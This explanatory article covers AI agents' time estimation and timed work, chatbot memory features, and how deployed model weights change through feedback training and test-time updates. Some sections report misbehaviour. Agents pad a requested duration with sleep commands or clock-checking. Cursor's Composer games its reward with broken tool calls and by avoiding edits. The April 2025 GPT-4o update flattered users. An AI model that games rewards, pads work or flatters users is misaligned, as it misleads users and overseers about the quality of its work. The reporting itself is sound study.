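Garikaparthi tested four models on 68 short tasks, from writing a "hello world" program to writing one that searches text for patterns. Each model estimated how many seconds each task would take before doing it.

| Model | Median ratio of estimate to actual time | Correlation with actual time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.11 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 3.60 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.78 | 0.18 |
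| OLMo3-7B | 0.55 | −0.06 |

A ratio of 1 would mean an exact estimate, and a correlation of 1 would mean estimates rose perfectly in line with actual times. GPT-5's estimates were about six times too high, but they tended to be longer for longer tasks. The small open models usually guessed too low, and their estimates had no clear relation to the actual times.

GPT-5's median estimate was 7.8 times too high at its lowest reasoning effort and 3.8 times too high at its highest. Garikaparthi explains that the extra reasoning slowed the work, which brought the actual times closer to the estimates without making the model better at predicting its speed.

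A model that can't estimate seconds might still correctly pick the longer of two tasks. With random pairs of tasks, the models were almost always right, but the times often differed by a factor of two to four, and simple rules such as "code takes longer than summaries" were enough to pick the longer task. Garikaparthi therefore chose 26 difficult pairs, including 11 in which the task that looked harder was faster. In one, FizzBuzz, a beginner's programming exercise, took 4.7 seconds, while the simpler job of swapping two variables took 20.3.

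GPT-5 picked the slower task in only 2 of those 11 pairs, which suggests that it judged time by apparent difficulty. A model guessing at random would do this badly about 3% of the time. The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, because the other three models scored close to chance. If all four were guessing, at least one would do this badly about 12% of the time. Also, the two times differed by less than a second in four of the 11 pairs.

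The models did no better after finishing a task. GPT-4o's estimates averaged 42 seconds for tasks that had taken 8 seconds. On longer jobs with tools, GPT-5 reorganised some old code in 67 seconds and then estimated that the work had taken about half an hour, which was 28 times too high. GPT-4o underestimated, giving about 30 seconds for a job that had run for ten minutes.

Feedback may help agents make better estimates. After Garikaparthi told GPT-5 how far off it had been on one task, its average overestimate fell from 13.2 times to 2.3 times. But the tasks before and after the feedback were different, so the choice of tasks may explain some of the improvement.

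### Working for a requested time

Newer agents can often look up the time while they work. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) tested three of these agents on 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks, including science questions, programming, office work and AI research. Each agent did every task three times, with a different requested duration each time. Each prompt ended with an instruction to work on the task "for a full" number of minutes or hours, ranging from one minute to 60 hours.

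Every agent could read a clock, so the test measured how well the agents used it to manage their time. They had to check the time themselves, whereas Sehgal and colleagues gave their negotiators a countdown in every message. A timer that the agent couldn't see or change measured each run.

| Agent | Within 5% of the requested time | Too early | Too late | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 63% | 3% | 34% | 1.18 times |
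| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 39% | 13% | 48% | 1.77 times |
| Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 4% | 55% | 41% | 2.86 times |

A typical error of a factor of 2 means an agent asked to work for 20 minutes might stop after 10 or after 40. Most of Astra's misses were small overruns on the shortest requests.

Fable took roughly as long as the task required, regardless of how long it was asked to work. It usually worked longer than asked when the requested time was short and stopped early when it was long. When asked to spend 16 times as long on a task, Fable worked only 1.9 times as long, compared with 5.0 times for Sol and 12.1 times for Astra. Fable responded more to the requested time on open-ended work, where there is always something left to improve. On one programming contest problem, it stopped after 3.6, 12 and 61 minutes when asked to work for 10, 40 and 150 minutes.

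An agent with a clock can still lose track of time. In one run, Fable had 75 seconds to answer a chemistry question but reasoned for ten minutes before it first checked the clock. It then wrote that it was checking to keep to the requested time, and gave its answer 15 minutes into the run. A model with a working internal sense of time should have noticed that it was far past the 75 seconds. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found that Fable generally counted from its first clock reading and ignored the time before it.

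### Separating the model from the harness

Fable ran in Claude Code and the other two agents in Codex, so the harness could have caused some of the difference. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko therefore ran Fable in Codex and Astra in Claude Code on 34 of the tasks and compared 98 runs for each pairing of agent and harness. Fable was on time in 5% of runs in Claude Code and 1% in Codex. Astra was on time in 27% of runs in Claude Code and 61% in Codex.

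Astra did worse in the unfamiliar harness, where all its misses were late, but it was still far better than Fable. The runs in swapped harnesses also went through a different provider, where each of Astra's steps took a median of 25 seconds. Steps that long can easily make an agent miss a 75-second target by more than 5%. Both models responded to longer requests much as they had in their usual harness, so most of the difference between them came from the models rather than the harnesses.

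Training probably affects how well agents judge the time their work takes. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko suggest that models can learn to control their running time through reinforcement learning that emphasises instructions about duration. Ma and colleagues tried something similar with a model of 8 billion weights. The model received no reward if it ran out of time, and a larger reward for a correct answer if it had used more of the time allowed.

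They then tested the trained model on competition maths problems with only three-quarters of the usual time. It finished 53% on time, compared with 30% for Qwen3-8B, an ordinary model of the same size. It also used a timer on every problem, while Qwen3-8B used one on 53%. The training may therefore have taught the model to check the time more reliably, without giving it any inner sense of duration.

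### Sleeping until the time is up

An agent can finish exactly on time without working the whole time. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko used transcripts to classify 158 of Astra's runs. In 14 of them, Astra seemed to finish and then ran a sleep command, which makes the computer wait. In another 74, it rechecked earlier work, which may or may not have been useful. In one 75-second request, Fable had its answer to a science question after about 20 seconds, then kept checking the clock until the time had passed.

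The museum's agent would count as on time for a two-hour request if it finished the catalogue in 30 minutes and slept for the other 90, which requires only a clock and a sleep command. Astra's 63% therefore measures how well it follows instructions about time, and is little evidence about whether it can feel time passing.

Waiting may also be harmless if there is nothing left to do. On nearly two-thirds of tasks, an agent scored the same with the longest request as with the shortest, although the longest was typically 16 times longer. Astra's score improved on only 23% of tasks.

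### Forecasts before starting

The researchers also had each agent forecast how long all 222 tasks would take, then ran the tasks in separate sessions with no requested duration or time limit.

| Agent | Forecasts that were too high | Median forecast | Median actual time | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 15 minutes | 6 minutes | 3.8 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | 66% | 15 minutes | 10 minutes | 2.9 times |
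| Claude Fable 5.1 | 63% | 15 minutes | 13 minutes | 2.6 times |

Fable was the worst at working for a requested time but had the smallest error in forecasting how long a task would take. An agent can keep to a requested time by checking the clock as it works, but this doesn't help it predict how long an unfamiliar task will take.

These agents usually overestimated how long their own tasks would take, whereas people tend to underestimate. One possible reason is that text about how long work takes mostly describes human work. But the agents weren't simply repeating human times. In an earlier study with Fable 5 and Sol, the forecast for a skilled human professional was about four times longer than Fable's forecast for itself and about three times longer than Sol's.

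An agent's estimates can also be accurate on average by coincidence. In another early study, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both forecast roughly an hour and a half for most programming tasks, whatever their actual length. Opus took 85 minutes on average, so its forecasts looked accurate, while GPT-5.5 took 17.5 minutes, so its forecasts looked far off.

### Estimates after finishing, with and without time cues

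The retrospective test in *AgentTime* comes closest to asking whether a model can sense elapsed time. For 23 tasks, the researchers took each agent's finished run and asked the model how many minutes it had taken. Ten tasks involved reproducing published research, ten were hard science questions and three were jobs in a computer terminal. The model answered twice under each of five conditions, which gave it less and less information:

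| What the model had when it answered | Result |
|---|---|
| The finished session, its usual tools and an elapsed-time tool | Almost exact |
| The finished session and its usual tools | Usually close |
| The finished session with all tools switched off | Little change |
| A transcript rebuilt from the session's log, with no tools | Little change |
| The rebuilt transcript without timestamps or other time cues | Much worse |

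Switching off the tools made little difference because the transcripts already contained evidence of how long the work took. Test programs reported results such as "Finished in 2.34s", and the agent's reasoning sometimes mentioned durations. File listings showed when the agent had created each file, so a model could subtract an early timestamp from a late one.

With the cues, Sol's estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.07, which is less than a minute for a ten-minute run. Without them, the factor was 5.38, so a typical estimate for the same run would be about 54 minutes or just under 2 minutes. Astra's and Fable's estimates were both off by a factor of about 2.6 without the cues. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko report that Astra's error grew 2.5-fold and Fable's 1.9-fold when the cues were removed, which implies factors of about 1.0 and 1.4 with them.

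The ten science questions caused most of the error for Sol and Astra. Without those questions, and with cues removed, the typical error was a factor of 1.7 for Sol, 1.4 for Astra and 2.0 for Fable. These figures are imprecise because only 13 tasks remain, but they are well below a fivefold error.

The science questions may have been unusually hard to time because the researchers removed the model's encrypted reasoning along with the time cues. An agent answering a science question without reference material spends most of its time reasoning, so the stripped transcript would contain little evidence of how much work it had done. The transcript of a research task would still include the commands and their results.

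It is also unclear what these runs contained, because the paper's introduction describes the short questions as padded to the requested time, but the methods section describes runs with no requested duration. If an agent had filled 20 minutes by checking a clock, removing the clock readings would hide most of that wait.

With the cues removed, Astra declined to give a number in 29 of its 46 first replies, and the researchers had to ask again for a best estimate. Fable declined eight times and Sol never did. Admitting that the transcript doesn't show the time is arguably the best answer, but the error figures count only the guess that followed.

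### An inner sense of time or an inference from text

Astra's results on the 13 research and terminal tasks could support the view that models have an internal sense of time. Even without timestamps, its estimates were fairly close, off by a factor of 1.4. The signals that Merzouk and colleagues found also make it plausible that a model keeps some internal measure of how much it has written.

A model could make the same estimates from what remained in the transcript. Training data contains many logs of timestamped commands, so a model can learn roughly how long it takes to install a software package or run a set of tests. It can then add up typical times for the commands it sees and estimate its own writing time from a guessed speed. If most runs take about the same time, using one typical figure for all of them would also be fairly accurate, as Opus 4.8's forecasts were.

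The length of a transcript is another clue to how long a run took. In an early study of 200 runs per harness, the number of visible events in the transcript correlated with running time slightly more strongly than the agent's own estimate did. The correlations were 0.91 and 0.86 in Claude Code, and 0.52 and 0.48 in Codex. This doesn't prove that the agents relied on length, and Ofengenden and Andriushchenko caution that the correlations don't show whether the estimates add any information beyond length.

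They suggest that the agents may have learned typical tool times or made assumptions about their own generation speed, and write that their experiments "do not distinguish these explanations". The experiments also cannot rule out an internal count of tokens, because commands, text and internal computation usually increase together in a longer run.

To tell whether an agent senses elapsed time or the amount of work done, researchers could run the same job on a fast server and a slow one, keeping the text identical and removing every time cue. An ordinary text model would receive the same tokens in both cases and should give the same estimate, even if one run took five times as long. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko list a related question for future work, whether agents estimate better if they know their own generation speed or run on much faster equipment.

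## How memory features carry information between conversations

An agent that has just put a museum's catalogue online starts its next job with the same weights. It can use information from the first job only if software saves text from that job and adds it to the context of the next one. Memory features in chatbots work the same way. The user, the model or a background process saves a piece of information to a database or file outside the model. Software then selects it for a later request, and the harness inserts it as text.

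### From a stated preference to a changed reply

Suppose a museum employee writes in a chat on November 3, "I write our display labels, and they have to be under 40 words." The model calls a tool that saves this as a short entry in the employee's account. The account already has entries about the museum's opening year, which the employee once had to correct, and a dog called Biscuit.

On December 5 the employee opens a new chat and asks for a label. The harness might give the model this input:

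| Part of the input | Text |
|---|---|
| Memories | "October 12, 2026: The museum opened in 1926, not 1962." "November 3, 2026: The user writes museum labels, which must be under 40 words." |
| Date | "December 5, 2026" |
| Request | "Write a label for our oldest cash register. We used it on opening day." |

Without the memories, the model might write 120 words and date the machine to 1962. With them, it might write, "Cash register, 1926. Our first visitors paid for their tickets at this machine on the day the museum opened." *TiMem* (2026) reproduces a prompt from LongMemEval, a widely used memory test, that has the same three parts.

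The entry about Biscuit stayed out because the software judged it irrelevant. A common way to do this is to turn the request and each entry into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then compare the lists:

similarity = (request · entry) / (‖request‖ × ‖entry‖)

The dot has the same meaning as in the attention formula, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a list as a vector. Real lists have hundreds of numbers or more, but this example uses two. If the request is (0.8, 0.6), the entry about labels is (0.6, 0.8) and the entry about the dog is (−0.6, 0.8), the request's similarity is 0.96 to the entry about labels and 0 to the entry about the dog. The software inserts the entries with the highest similarity.

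### What ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini keep

ChatGPT's first memory feature, launched in April 2024, kept a list of facts, mostly ones users had asked it to remember. A year later, OpenAI added a background process that reads past chats and picks out useful information without being asked. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a more capable version, released in June 2026. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the improved memory continually updates a broad summary, and some users can switch back to the older list. Depending on the plan and region, ChatGPT can also draw on past chats, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail.

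Claude's memory used to combine a user's chats into one summary every 24 hours, and some enterprise customers still have that version. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that Claude now saves separate topics during a chat, so if a user mentions a new deadline, the next conversation can already use it. By default, Claude doesn't save sensitive subjects such as health or politics. It never saves government ID numbers or financial account numbers, even if the user asks.

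According to Google's privacy information (2026), Gemini keeps instructions that users give it and generates insights from their past chats. In November, Google began rolling out a page called Memory summary, which sorts what Gemini has stored into categories such as work and relationships and shows a history of changes. Google officially limits the page to adult subscribers in the United States, but Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit*, reports finding it on a free account in another country.

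| Product | Where users can read and edit memories | What happens if the user deletes the original chat |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Settings, Personalization, Memory | A separately saved memory remains |
| Claude | Settings, Memory | The saved topic remains |
| Gemini | Settings, Personal Intelligence, Memory summary | Gemini stops using that chat to personalise replies |

The older version of Claude's memory removed information from deleted chats, so users who remember that rule may now leave behind more than they intend. In ChatGPT, a user who wants to remove a fact completely has to delete the saved memory, the chat it came from and any other source that contains it. OpenAI may still keep a log of the deleted memory for up to 30 days. The option "Don't mention this again" only makes ChatGPT less likely to bring the fact up. For facts from connected apps, Google similarly tells users to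 delete the chats and disconnect the app, because Gemini could find the fact again in whichever remains.

Users can't always see everything a product might use. OpenAI warns that ChatGPT's memory summary leaves out some details and that the list of sources under a reply may be incomplete. Gemini has shown a label when it used saved information, but the label sometimes appears by mistake, according to Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*. All three products offer temporary or incognito chats that don't add to memory.

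### Searching old chats and summarising long ones

A saved entry contains only what a person or the software chose to save. If the employee asks, "What did we decide about the entrance sign?", the answer may exist only in an old transcript. On paid plans, Claude can search past chats, and the search appears in the conversation as a tool call. The harness adds the retrieved passages to the context, with links to the original chats. Searches inside a project cover only that project's chats, while searches outside projects exclude project chats.

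Search preserves the original wording, but the model has to identify when a search is needed. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT searches a user's history only when earlier context seems likely to help.

Compaction, in which the harness replaces old turns with a summary, carries information forward within a single conversation. Replacing 150,000 tokens with a 2,000-token summary frees 148,000 tokens for new work. But the summary might record that the employee wants museum labels and omit the 40-word limit. In a long session, the harness may also summarise earlier summaries. If a detail has a 90% chance of being kept in each round (an invented figure), the chance that it remains after five rounds is 0.9⁵, or 59%. Instruction files such as CLAUDE.md, which Claude Code reloads after each compaction, reduce this risk.

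### Notes that agents write for themselves

An agent can also write such files itself. Suppose the museum's agent finds that the catalogue website rejects images larger than 5 megabytes. It can save a note about this or a skill file, a set of instructions for a particular kind of task. A later run can load the file before uploading anything. Gemini's task agent saves text files and code on a remote computer, where users can review and delete them. Google warns that these files can include sensitive information from connected apps.

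In *LongMemEval-V2*, Wu, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested how well memory systems turn an agent's past work into knowledge of this kind. They collected records of agents using customised websites, including an online shop, a forum and an office system. They then wrote 451 questions about page layouts, the steps of a task, recurring problems, and assumptions that hold on most websites but not on these. Each memory system processed up to about 500 records, or 115 million tokens. For each question, it then selected at most 200,000 tokens of evidence, which a separate model used to answer.

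| Memory system | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Simple search over pieces of the records | 40.1% |
| Best existing search-based system | 48.5% |
| Search over observations, events and strategy notes | 57.8% |
| Codex, with the records stored as files | 69.3% |
| A coding agent with added guides and search scripts | 72.5% |

No model scored above 14.1% when given only the questions, so the systems got most of their correct answers from the records. Many answers appeared only in records of failed attempts, so a system that saved only successes would have missed them. The coding agents were accurate but slow, with Codex taking about three minutes per question, nearly seven times as long as the search over notes.

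Finding the right record was much of the difficulty, but not all of it. When the researchers gave GPT-5.4-mini the exact evidence along with summary notes, it answered 95% of the questions about fixed features such as page layouts but only 47% of those about recurring problems. Each question about a recurring problem came with a screenshot and a message from an inexperienced worker, so the model had to recognise an old problem in a new situation.

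*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) measures whether agents do better work more directly than questions about a website can. It gives agents professional tasks, lets each harness determine what to keep from earlier ones, and scores the resulting work.

### Tests of memory in conversations

The original LongMemEval has 500 questions about chats between a user and an assistant. *Beyond Dialogue Time* (2026) reports that the standard history for each question has about 115,000 tokens in 30 to 40 sessions, and that a larger version has 1.5 million tokens. Some questions require a fact from one session, and others require combining facts from several. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) describes the most revealing questions as those about facts that later changed and those about when something was true. The test also includes questions that can't be answered from the history, and the correct response to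 these is to decline.

Results vary widely between systems. The first four rows below come from *MemReader* (2026) and the last from *Eywa* (2026):

| Memory system | Facts that changed | Times and dates | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRIX | 52.6% | 25.6% | 43.5% |
| Zep | 74.4% | 54.1% | 63.8% |
| Mem0 | 66.7% | 72.2% | 66.4% |
| Memobase | 89.7% | 75.9% | 72.4% |
| Eywa | 96.2% | 87.2% | 88.2% |

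Both papers present their own memory systems, and differences in their set-ups may explain part of Eywa's lead. Eywa's developers sorted its 59 failures by cause. In 12 cases the system never saved the fact. In 27 it saved the fact but didn't retrieve it, and in 12 more it found the fact but dropped it before building the final context. Another seven failures were on questions that required combining several memories. In the remaining case, the model had the evidence in its context but failed to use it.

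LoCoMo, an older test, is now a poor measure of memory because its conversations average about 9,000 tokens, so a current model can read a whole one at once. *Memanto* (2026) notes more broadly that as context windows grow, scores depend more on how well the model reasons and less on the design of its memory. *ATANT v1.1* (2026) objects that LongMemEval presents old and new facts in a single prompt, and so doesn't test whether a new fact replaces an old one across sessions. That criticism is fair when a model reads the full history, but it applies less to systems like Agent Zero Memory, which first build a store from the sessions and then answer from it.

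A high score on LongMemEval also doesn't mean a system understands its user. *Beyond Recall* (2026) points out that every answer in the test is stated outright in the conversation, and that the test leaves out how a person reasons. A system could recall all of the museum employee's label rules and still misjudge which draft the employee would prefer.

### When a memory is out of date

If the museum raises its label limit to 60 words, the employee's account may end up with one entry for 40 words and another for 60. Both entries score high on similarity because both are about label length, but the scores don't show which is current. Without dates on the entries, the model has to guess. Dates would let it prefer the newer entry, though models often neglect timestamps.

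A single entry can also become false over time. OpenAI gives the example of a user who mentioned being in Singapore, went home to California and later asked for takeaway food "tonight". Relying on the outdated memory, ChatGPT gave the time in Singapore and recommended all-night restaurants there. OpenAI's background process is supposed to prevent this by changing "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip. But if the user cancelled the trip without telling ChatGPT, the update would record a trip that never happened.

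OpenAI's internal tests suggest that the process helps. Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* reports that accuracy on time-sensitive questions rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1% in 2026. Recall of facts rose from 67.9% to 82.8%, and the score for following users' preferences rose from 55.3% to 71.3%. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* gives an earlier score of 31.4% for following preferences.

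Mistakes of this kind matter more when an assistant acts on its memories. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) introduces a test in which an agent must use the latest value of a fact while carrying out a task, and a program checks the outcome. An agent that can state a customer's new address but ships the parcel to the old one would fail. The test in *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) likewise requires replies to avoid information that later conversations have made invalid.

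### Whether a model with a memory store learns

Anthropic describes memory as turning Claude into a "knowledgeable collaborator that builds understanding over time". That understanding accumulates as stored text, and the model itself remains stateless. The museum employee can read the entry about labels, change 40 to 60 and see the effect in the next chat, which nobody can do with a fact spread across billions of weights. The entry affects only that employee's chats, or only one project if the employee saved it there. Entries also take up context, so fifty entries of 30 tokens each would add 1,500 tokens to every request, while a fact in the weights adds none.

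People who say that an assistant with a memory feature learns define learning by its results. If an employee states a rule once and the assistant follows it a month later in a different conversation, they count that as learning. In *LongMemEval-V2*, access to past work raised accuracy from at most 14.1% to 72.5%, though the lower figure excludes questions with false premises. On this view, it doesn't matter whether knowledge is in an experienced employee's head or in their notes, because a company that replaced the notes with blank pages would lose something real.

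Critics compare the model to a temporary worker who arrives every morning with no memory of the job and has to read a file left by earlier workers. The worker stays the same even if the file gets better. The weak results on recurring problems give this comparison some support, because the model missed the lesson more than half the time despite having the right evidence. An experienced worker might recognise the problem immediately. However, people also fail to apply what they have learned, so poor use of notes shows that the learning is limited rather than absent.

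Saying that the whole system learns is reasonable, as long as this doesn't imply that the model has changed. Anthropic has an experimental feature for moving memories between Claude and other companies' assistants. If the employee exported the entry about labels to another assistant and then reset Claude's memory, the other assistant could keep to 40 words, but the employee would have to tell Claude again.

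## How the weights of deployed models do change

A memory feature does not change a model's weights. Developers usually change the weights between versions, by training the old model further or replacing it with a new one. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, has released new weights several times in a single day. Researchers are also experimenting with models that update their weights as they read.

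### From a chat to a later version

A museum employee who gets the wrong opening year from a chatbot might correct it and click the thumbs-down button. If the account's settings allow it, the company can store the chat and the rating and train on them months later. It first tries to remove private details, though neither OpenAI nor Anthropic promises to remove all of them. OpenAI promises in its data policy of March 2026 to reduce the amount of personal information in its training data. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) mentions automated tools that filter or obscure sensitive data.

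OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updated a ChatGPT model. Engineers started with a base model and fine-tuned it on good responses written by people or other models. They then used reinforcement learning, scoring replies on several criteria, including correctness, safety and whether users liked them.

A thumbs-down on the museum answer can lower the score of similar replies, which might make a later model more hesitant about the dates of small museums, but it doesn't contain the right year. To learn 1926, the model would need training text that contains it, such as the employee's correction or the museum's website. A single mention in a huge collection of text might have no noticeable effect.

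OpenAI's engineers tested many small changes separately and combined the promising ones in a candidate model. The candidate then went through automated tests, conversations with expert testers and safety checks. Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the candidate to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and usage with those of people who still had the old version.

### Whose chats the companies train on

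The three largest chatbot companies have different rules for personal accounts. Google's are in its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, last updated in October 2026.

| Company | When it may train on a user's chats | Chats it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Unless the user opts out | Temporary chats, while they remain temporary |
| Anthropic | If the user allows it | Incognito chats and, in future training, deleted chats |
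| Google | While the "Keep activity" setting is on | Temporary chats |

Rating a chat can allow a company to train on it even when the user has turned these settings off. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says that when a user gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the company stores the entire conversation for up to five years and may train on it after separating it from the user's ID. Anthropic may also use chats flagged by its safety systems to train the models its safeguards team uses. If a Gemini user with "Keep activity" off sends feedback, Google collects up to the last 24 hours of that user's chats with it.

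Google's human reviewers also read some chats and suggest better responses, which the company uses to improve its models. Google disconnects the reviewed chats from the user's account and keeps them for up to three years, even if the user deletes the originals.

OpenAI and Anthropic have stricter rules for business customers, whose data they don't train on by default. If the museum built its visitor chatbot on either company's developer interface, visitors' corrections would normally stay out of the training data.

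According to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, opting out of training doesn't remove a user's data from models already trained or from training runs already started. Anthropic stops using the stored chats only in later runs.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on April 24 and 25, 2025, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Someone who described the same quarrel to ChatGPT on the Wednesday before the update and the Saturday after it could have received very different advice, even though they had taught the model nothing in between.

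Late on Sunday, OpenAI responded by editing the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with them, so training on their ratings can make a model more agreeable. Because OpenAI made the changes together, the episode doesn't show how much the ratings contributed.

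Before release, the automated test results were generally good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to let behaviour problems block a release, even when the metrics are good.

### New weights every few hours

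Most companies take months to train on user feedback. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe a much faster cycle. Tab, the Cursor model that suggests a programmer's next edit, handles more than 400 million requests a day. Programmers accept a suggestion by pressing the Tab key, so every suggestion produces feedback.

Cursor wanted Tab to learn when to stay silent. Suppose it should make a suggestion only if the programmer has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. Training could then give 0.75 points for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, the average reward for a suggestion is:

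0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so a model trained to maximise its reward should make a suggestion only in those cases. Cursor's real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion.

The training method requires feedback on suggestions from the current version of the model, so after each update Cursor has to release the new version to collect more data. At the time of the article, releasing a version and collecting the data took between one and a half and two hours.

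The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so programmers benefited mostly from seeing fewer unwanted suggestions.

Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, its model for larger programming jobs. According to *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, the company can release an improved version as often as every five hours. In each cycle it collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, calculates rewards, adjusts all the weights and tests the result before release. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

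Composer also learned to get better scores without doing better work. Cursor at first discarded examples containing invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to write broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a negative reward. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

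Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with when real users judge the work, because a programmer whose program is broken will complain. This is probably true of many programming errors, but it is less reassuring when users like the fault, as some liked GPT-4o's flattery.

In Cursor's cycle, people's use of the model helps to train it. A programmer who rejects a suggestion in the morning may use different weights in the afternoon, and that rejection may have helped to change them. Each version's weights still stay fixed while it produces an answer. The rejection is one of a huge number of signals, and the new weights go to other programmers too. For the model to remember a particular rule for the rest of the day, the rule has to be in the context.

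Fast releases haven't replaced larger ones. Cursor built Composer 2.5, a named release, on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

### Training on the text just read

A model could also update its weights without waiting for a new release. In dynamic evaluation, software computes the loss on text the model has just read and takes a training step:

new weights = old weights − (step size × gradient of the loss on the text just read)

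Suppose the museum's letter from 1926 contains the old spelling "connexion", and a tiny model has to choose between that and "connection". Its one weight, w, determines the probability of the old spelling:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−w))

If w starts at −2, the old spelling gets a probability of 11.9%. When "connexion" appears, the loss is −ln(0.119), or 2.13, and the gradient is p − 1, or −0.881. With a step size of 0.5, the new weight is −2 + 0.5 × 0.881, or −1.56, which raises the probability to 17.4%. A second "connexion" raises it to 24.1%.

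In *Revisiting Dynamic Evaluation* (2024), Rannen-Triki, Bornschein and colleagues tested the method at Google DeepMind on small models, with at most a billion weights. They used 100 old books, joined into one sequence of 11.8 million tokens. They measured the loss on new text before training on it, so a model couldn't improve its score by seeing that text first.

| Treatment of the weights | Average loss per token |
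|---|---|
| Fixed | 2.26 |
| Updated throughout all 100 books | 2.23 |
| Updated, but reset at the start of each book | 2.20 |

The best result corresponds to a typical probability of 11.1% for the correct token, up from 10.4% with fixed weights. That version reset the weights after each book, which helped because a model that had adapted to one book often did worse at the start of the next. Dynamic evaluation helped most when the books differed greatly from the model's earlier training text.

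In *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?*, Saka (2026) tried a similar method on newer open models. After every 128 tokens, the software adjusted certain matrices in the last quarter of the model's layers. It restored the original weights before each new document, so no update affected another reader's document. The models could attend to only the latest 2,048 tokens.

The weight updates reduced the loss by 5% to 8% in three models with conventional attention. On 20 books, Qwen3-1.7B had a loss of 3.093 with fixed weights. Letting the model attend to 32,000 tokens instead of 2,048 hardly changed the loss, but updating the weights reduced it to 2.922.

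That sounds like a good substitute for a long context, but the updated models couldn't recall what they had read. Saka tested this with documents that were too long for the short window. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B:

| Task | Whole document in context | Only the end in context | Only the end in context, weights updated on the whole document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding facts in 4,000 tokens | 84% | 32% | 31% |
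| Finding facts in 16,000 tokens | 81% | 18% | 18% |
| Answering a question from a 16,000-token text | 39% | 11% | 12% |

Saka concludes that the updates moved the model's predictions towards the document's vocabulary and style. After a few pages of the museum's letter, such a model would be more likely to predict "connexion", but it couldn't name the builder mentioned on the first page once that page had left its context.

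### Layers with a state that learns

In Saka's tests, dynamic evaluation reduced loss only slightly for two other models, by 0.5% for Qwen3.5-4B and 0.8% for Qwen3.8-27B. Three quarters of their layers use Gated DeltaNet, a form of linear attention that already performs a similar update for every token.

Each of these layers keeps a matrix called a state. When a token arrives, the layer computes a key and a value and uses the key to look up what the state currently returns. It then corrects the state:

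new state = old state + β × (value − recalled value) × key

β controls the size of the correction. In a simplified case where every quantity is one number and the key is 1, suppose the state is 0, the value is 10 and β is 0.5. The state becomes 5, and if the same key and value appear again, it becomes 7.5. This is gradient descent on half the squared difference between the value and the recalled value, with β as the step size. (The real layers also have a gate that can fade the old state.)

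So these Qwen models do something very like training during ordinary use, but they update a state matrix while the weights that compute the keys, values and β stay fixed. The state lasts for one sequence and is used only in the conversation that produced it. Running the same text through the same weights rebuilds it, as with a key-value cache, so it makes more sense to count it as part of how a model reads its context than as training. It also differs from the implicit update that researchers use to describe ordinary attention, because the hardware actually stores and changes the state matrix.

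Other designs use test-time training, in which the model updates some of its weights on the input it is processing. In TTT layers and Titans, developers train a memory module together with the rule that updates it. TTT-E2E and In-Place TTT train the whole model to make good use of its own updates. Saka notes that the papers on these last two methods reported better retrieval after training on tens of billions of tokens. His own experiments used models that hadn't been trained this way, so their failure to retrieve facts isn't evidence against test-time training in general.

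These updates are usually short-lived as well. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tested In-Place TTT on Qwen3-8B, resetting the updates between inputs. The model's performance stayed mostly flat or declined as it moved through three kinds of task. A method that discards its updates after each input can help a model read a document but can't help it build skill across documents.

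### Writing a document into the weights

If the museum wanted a model to keep a fact for months, it could train the model repeatedly on a sentence containing the fact. Saka trained Qwen3-4B this way on 30 facts, one after another, with 20 passes each. The model's score on school maths problems fell from 86.5% to 48.5%. Of those 38 percentage points, 24 were lost because the model stopped marking its answers in the required format, and 14 because its reasoning got worse.

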